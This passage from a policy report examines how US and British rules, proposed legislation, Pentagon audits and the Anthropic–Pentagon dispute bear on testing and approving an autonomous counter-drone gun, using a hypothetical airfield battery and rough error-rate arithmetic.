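| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, as is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Reprogramming | No specific check | Tests have shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

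These are sensible questions, but the directive attaches no numbers to them. It requires tests to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, and the reviewers have to translate that standard into an error rate. An assurance case would give them a specific error rate to accept or reject.

The directive requires new reviews of a modified weapon only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. One monthly retraining probably would not meet that threshold, but twelve might produce a very different network, and the directive has no rule for judging the combined effect of small changes.

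In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Even under a waiver, the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

### The lawyers and the British route

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

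The lawyers have to decide, among other things, whether a force can aim the weapon at a specific military target. A rifle's design answers that question, but for the battery the answer depends on measured error rates, which differ by mode and by weather, so the lawyers need the assurance case as much as the engineers do. A favourable opinion on consent mode would not cover independent mode. It also would not make any particular shot lawful, because the commander still has to apply the rules on attack each time.

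Britain's JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, so it would apply to the battery in every mode, including the veto mode, which does not need senior review in America. It also makes senior officers in each part of the Ministry of Defence responsible for how that part uses AI. American policy requires stricter review, but of fewer weapons, while many of the British rules are only recommendations. Outsiders cannot tell which approach would stop more bad systems, because that depends on how officials apply it, and neither government publishes enough about the weapons it rejects.

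### A rewrite that has not appeared

NSPM-11 allowed 90 days, until 3 September 2026, for updating Directive 3000.09. The White House also gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the updated directive or the standard methods.

Officials may still have met the deadlines. The test methods go first to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, some of them may be classified, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". According to Breaking Defense, Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, thought the 90-day deadline was tight but feasible if the changes to the directive were modest. Any delay may mean that the changes are larger, or just that the paperwork is slow. Meanwhile, the makers of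 a system like the battery have to design it under the 2023 exemptions without knowing whether those will be kept.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help anyone who relies on an assurance case. For example, if the battery's maker could update the network remotely, the squadron might be relying on 2,995 passes by a network the gun no longer used.

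### What Congress may add

Senators Coons and Reed introduced their bill three days after NSPM-11. It would write much of the directive's review process into law and sort autonomous weapons into two levels by risk. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, while Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The battery would be Level 2. The levels would change little for weapons, however, because the Senate text requires the same reviews for both.

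A verification would last three years, which is an improvement on the directive's open-ended approvals. But because similar variants would inherit it, one review could cover up to 36 monthly versions of the battery's network. The requirement to test new operating states would apply to a new mode, but not to a network that had become worse at recognising helicopters.

The bill would also give the official responsible for developing new technology the main say on whether it is ready. That official, the under secretary for research and engineering, would conduct the first review alone and the second in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The directive, by contrast, requires three officials with different responsibilities to agree.

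Its exemption for operator-supervised weapons is also wider than the directive's, because it does not require the weapon to defend a base, vehicle or ship with people on board. Another exemption covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. To use it, the secretary of defense would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives, notify Congress, and wait 30 days to see whether a defence committee objects. Comparing the weapon with supervised alternatives is at least the right test for independent mode, since a badly supervised gun could be more dangerous than a well-tested automatic one.

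On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes text that largely follows the earlier bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes requirements that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete. Systems would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records are close to the log that an investigator of the battery would want. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be especially useful for rare errors because staff at one airfield may see too few of them to notice a pattern.

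None of this was law by late November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the House and Senate were still negotiating a final bill, and Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include strong limits. If the final bill omits the provisions, they may well return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

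### Who is left to check

Reviews also need people to do them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its policy on responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 reported AI uses across the department as of February.

The auditors surveyed officials from ten of these projects, which included automatic target recognition. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

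The six teams that found risks may have done so because they looked for them, so that figure is not bad news in itself. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because an assurance case goes out of date once nobody checks whether its assumptions still hold. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of 378 are too few to show how common the problem is.

The division meant to help such teams had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced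 during that time. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had earlier told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a more direct role in approving weapons. It sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides when a modified weapon needs new tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Legal 500 reports that the same request includes $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance. The Senate committee's text would make the smaller office responsible for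 ensuring that every covered system works as expected against an adapting enemy.

The people who want the weapons could also gain more control over testing them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate provision that would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority to run its own operational tests. The command's testers would know the systems well and could work quickly. But their commander would also be responsible for getting drones to the troops, so an independent office would need enough staff to check their results.

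### Delay as a risk

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment". His memorandum of 28 September 2026 applies this argument to the kind of weapon in the airfield example. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the memorandum's central sentence: "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions."

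The memorandum requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov, its other main rules are these:

- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
- If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.
- When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while longer-term paperwork continues.
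- Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a revised version of the guidance dated 5 November. The revision instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". It also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser and removes a line about coordinating fielding reviews with a deputy general counsel.

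Much of this is reasonable. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. A reviewer who refuses a good system rarely gets the blame when a drone later destroys an aircraft, so recording the harm a refusal could cause corrects a bias towards refusing. The memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons in operations, and under it a delivered system counts as a success only if crews have the training and authority to use it lawfully and safely.

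However, the rules may create the opposite bias, because a reviewer who doubts the battery must defend a refusal in writing to a task force whose job is to speed up such weapons. The ban on repeat reviews saves time when two bases are alike, but passing at a desert airfield is little evidence that a battery will work at a foggy one. Another review would depend on whether officials treat the second airfield as a different use or a retrained network as a material change.

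Critics of the emphasis on speed also point out that an untested weapon may not provide the protection that justified the hurry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He argues that testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do, and that commanders need to know this to decide when to use it. Senators Reed, Warner and Coons wrote in September that agencies seemed to have put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. The collision between the Navy's drone boats supports the critics' argument, although it happened in a trial.

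Others, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, want to ban some of these weapons. An assurance case cannot resolve an objection in principle to letting a machine choose whom to kill. That objection is much weaker against a gun that shoots at uncrewed drones, where the moral danger comes from mistakes.

The dispute over how quickly to field the battery is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose drones attack the airfield once a month, each attack damages one parked aircraft, and the battery would prevent three-quarters of the damage. Waiting 75 days for a full test would leave about two more aircraft damaged. If the squadron connected the gun for that whole period, about 3,000 friendly aircraft would pass it. At 1 wrong shot in 1,000 passes, the gun would fire at three aircraft with people on board.

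The squadron could also connect the gun only during a declared attack. If one friendly pass in 100 happens during an attack, only 30 aircraft would be exposed. Nobody would know the true error rate yet, and it may be higher in the confusion of an attack, but even at ten times the limit, the expected number of wrong shots would be 0.3. The base would keep nearly all the protection. An interim approval with that condition, an expiry date and a requirement to finish the test is easier to defend than a refusal or a general permission. This would be a form of staged fielding, but the directive would still apply because it counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype.

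### A supplier that set its own limits

The best-known dispute over AI's readiness for weapons arose outside any review, between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but had to be free to use the models for every lawful purpose. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January AI strategy had already called for models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

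The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

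NSPM-11 has since turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including its rule that no supplier may be able to prevent the use of a system troops depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the termination rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

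The Pentagon has a good argument that it should be the one to decide. Under Directive 3000.09, a fully autonomous weapon that used Claude to choose targets would normally need both senior reviews, and government testers would have to assess its reliability. If the supplier could switch the model off during a battle, the weapon would have another way to fail. Anthropic's argument about the evidence is also good. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests leaves out generative AI, so the reviewers would have no established way to show that the model was ready. Neither side has published an error rate for Claude on any weapon task, and the models have improved since February.

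The court rulings concern the company's speech and its power over its own software, so reliability remains a question for testers. An assurance case should list a maker's warning among the known gaps, next to the tests that would confirm or refute it. If suppliers conclude that such warnings lose them contracts, they will give testers fewer warnings.
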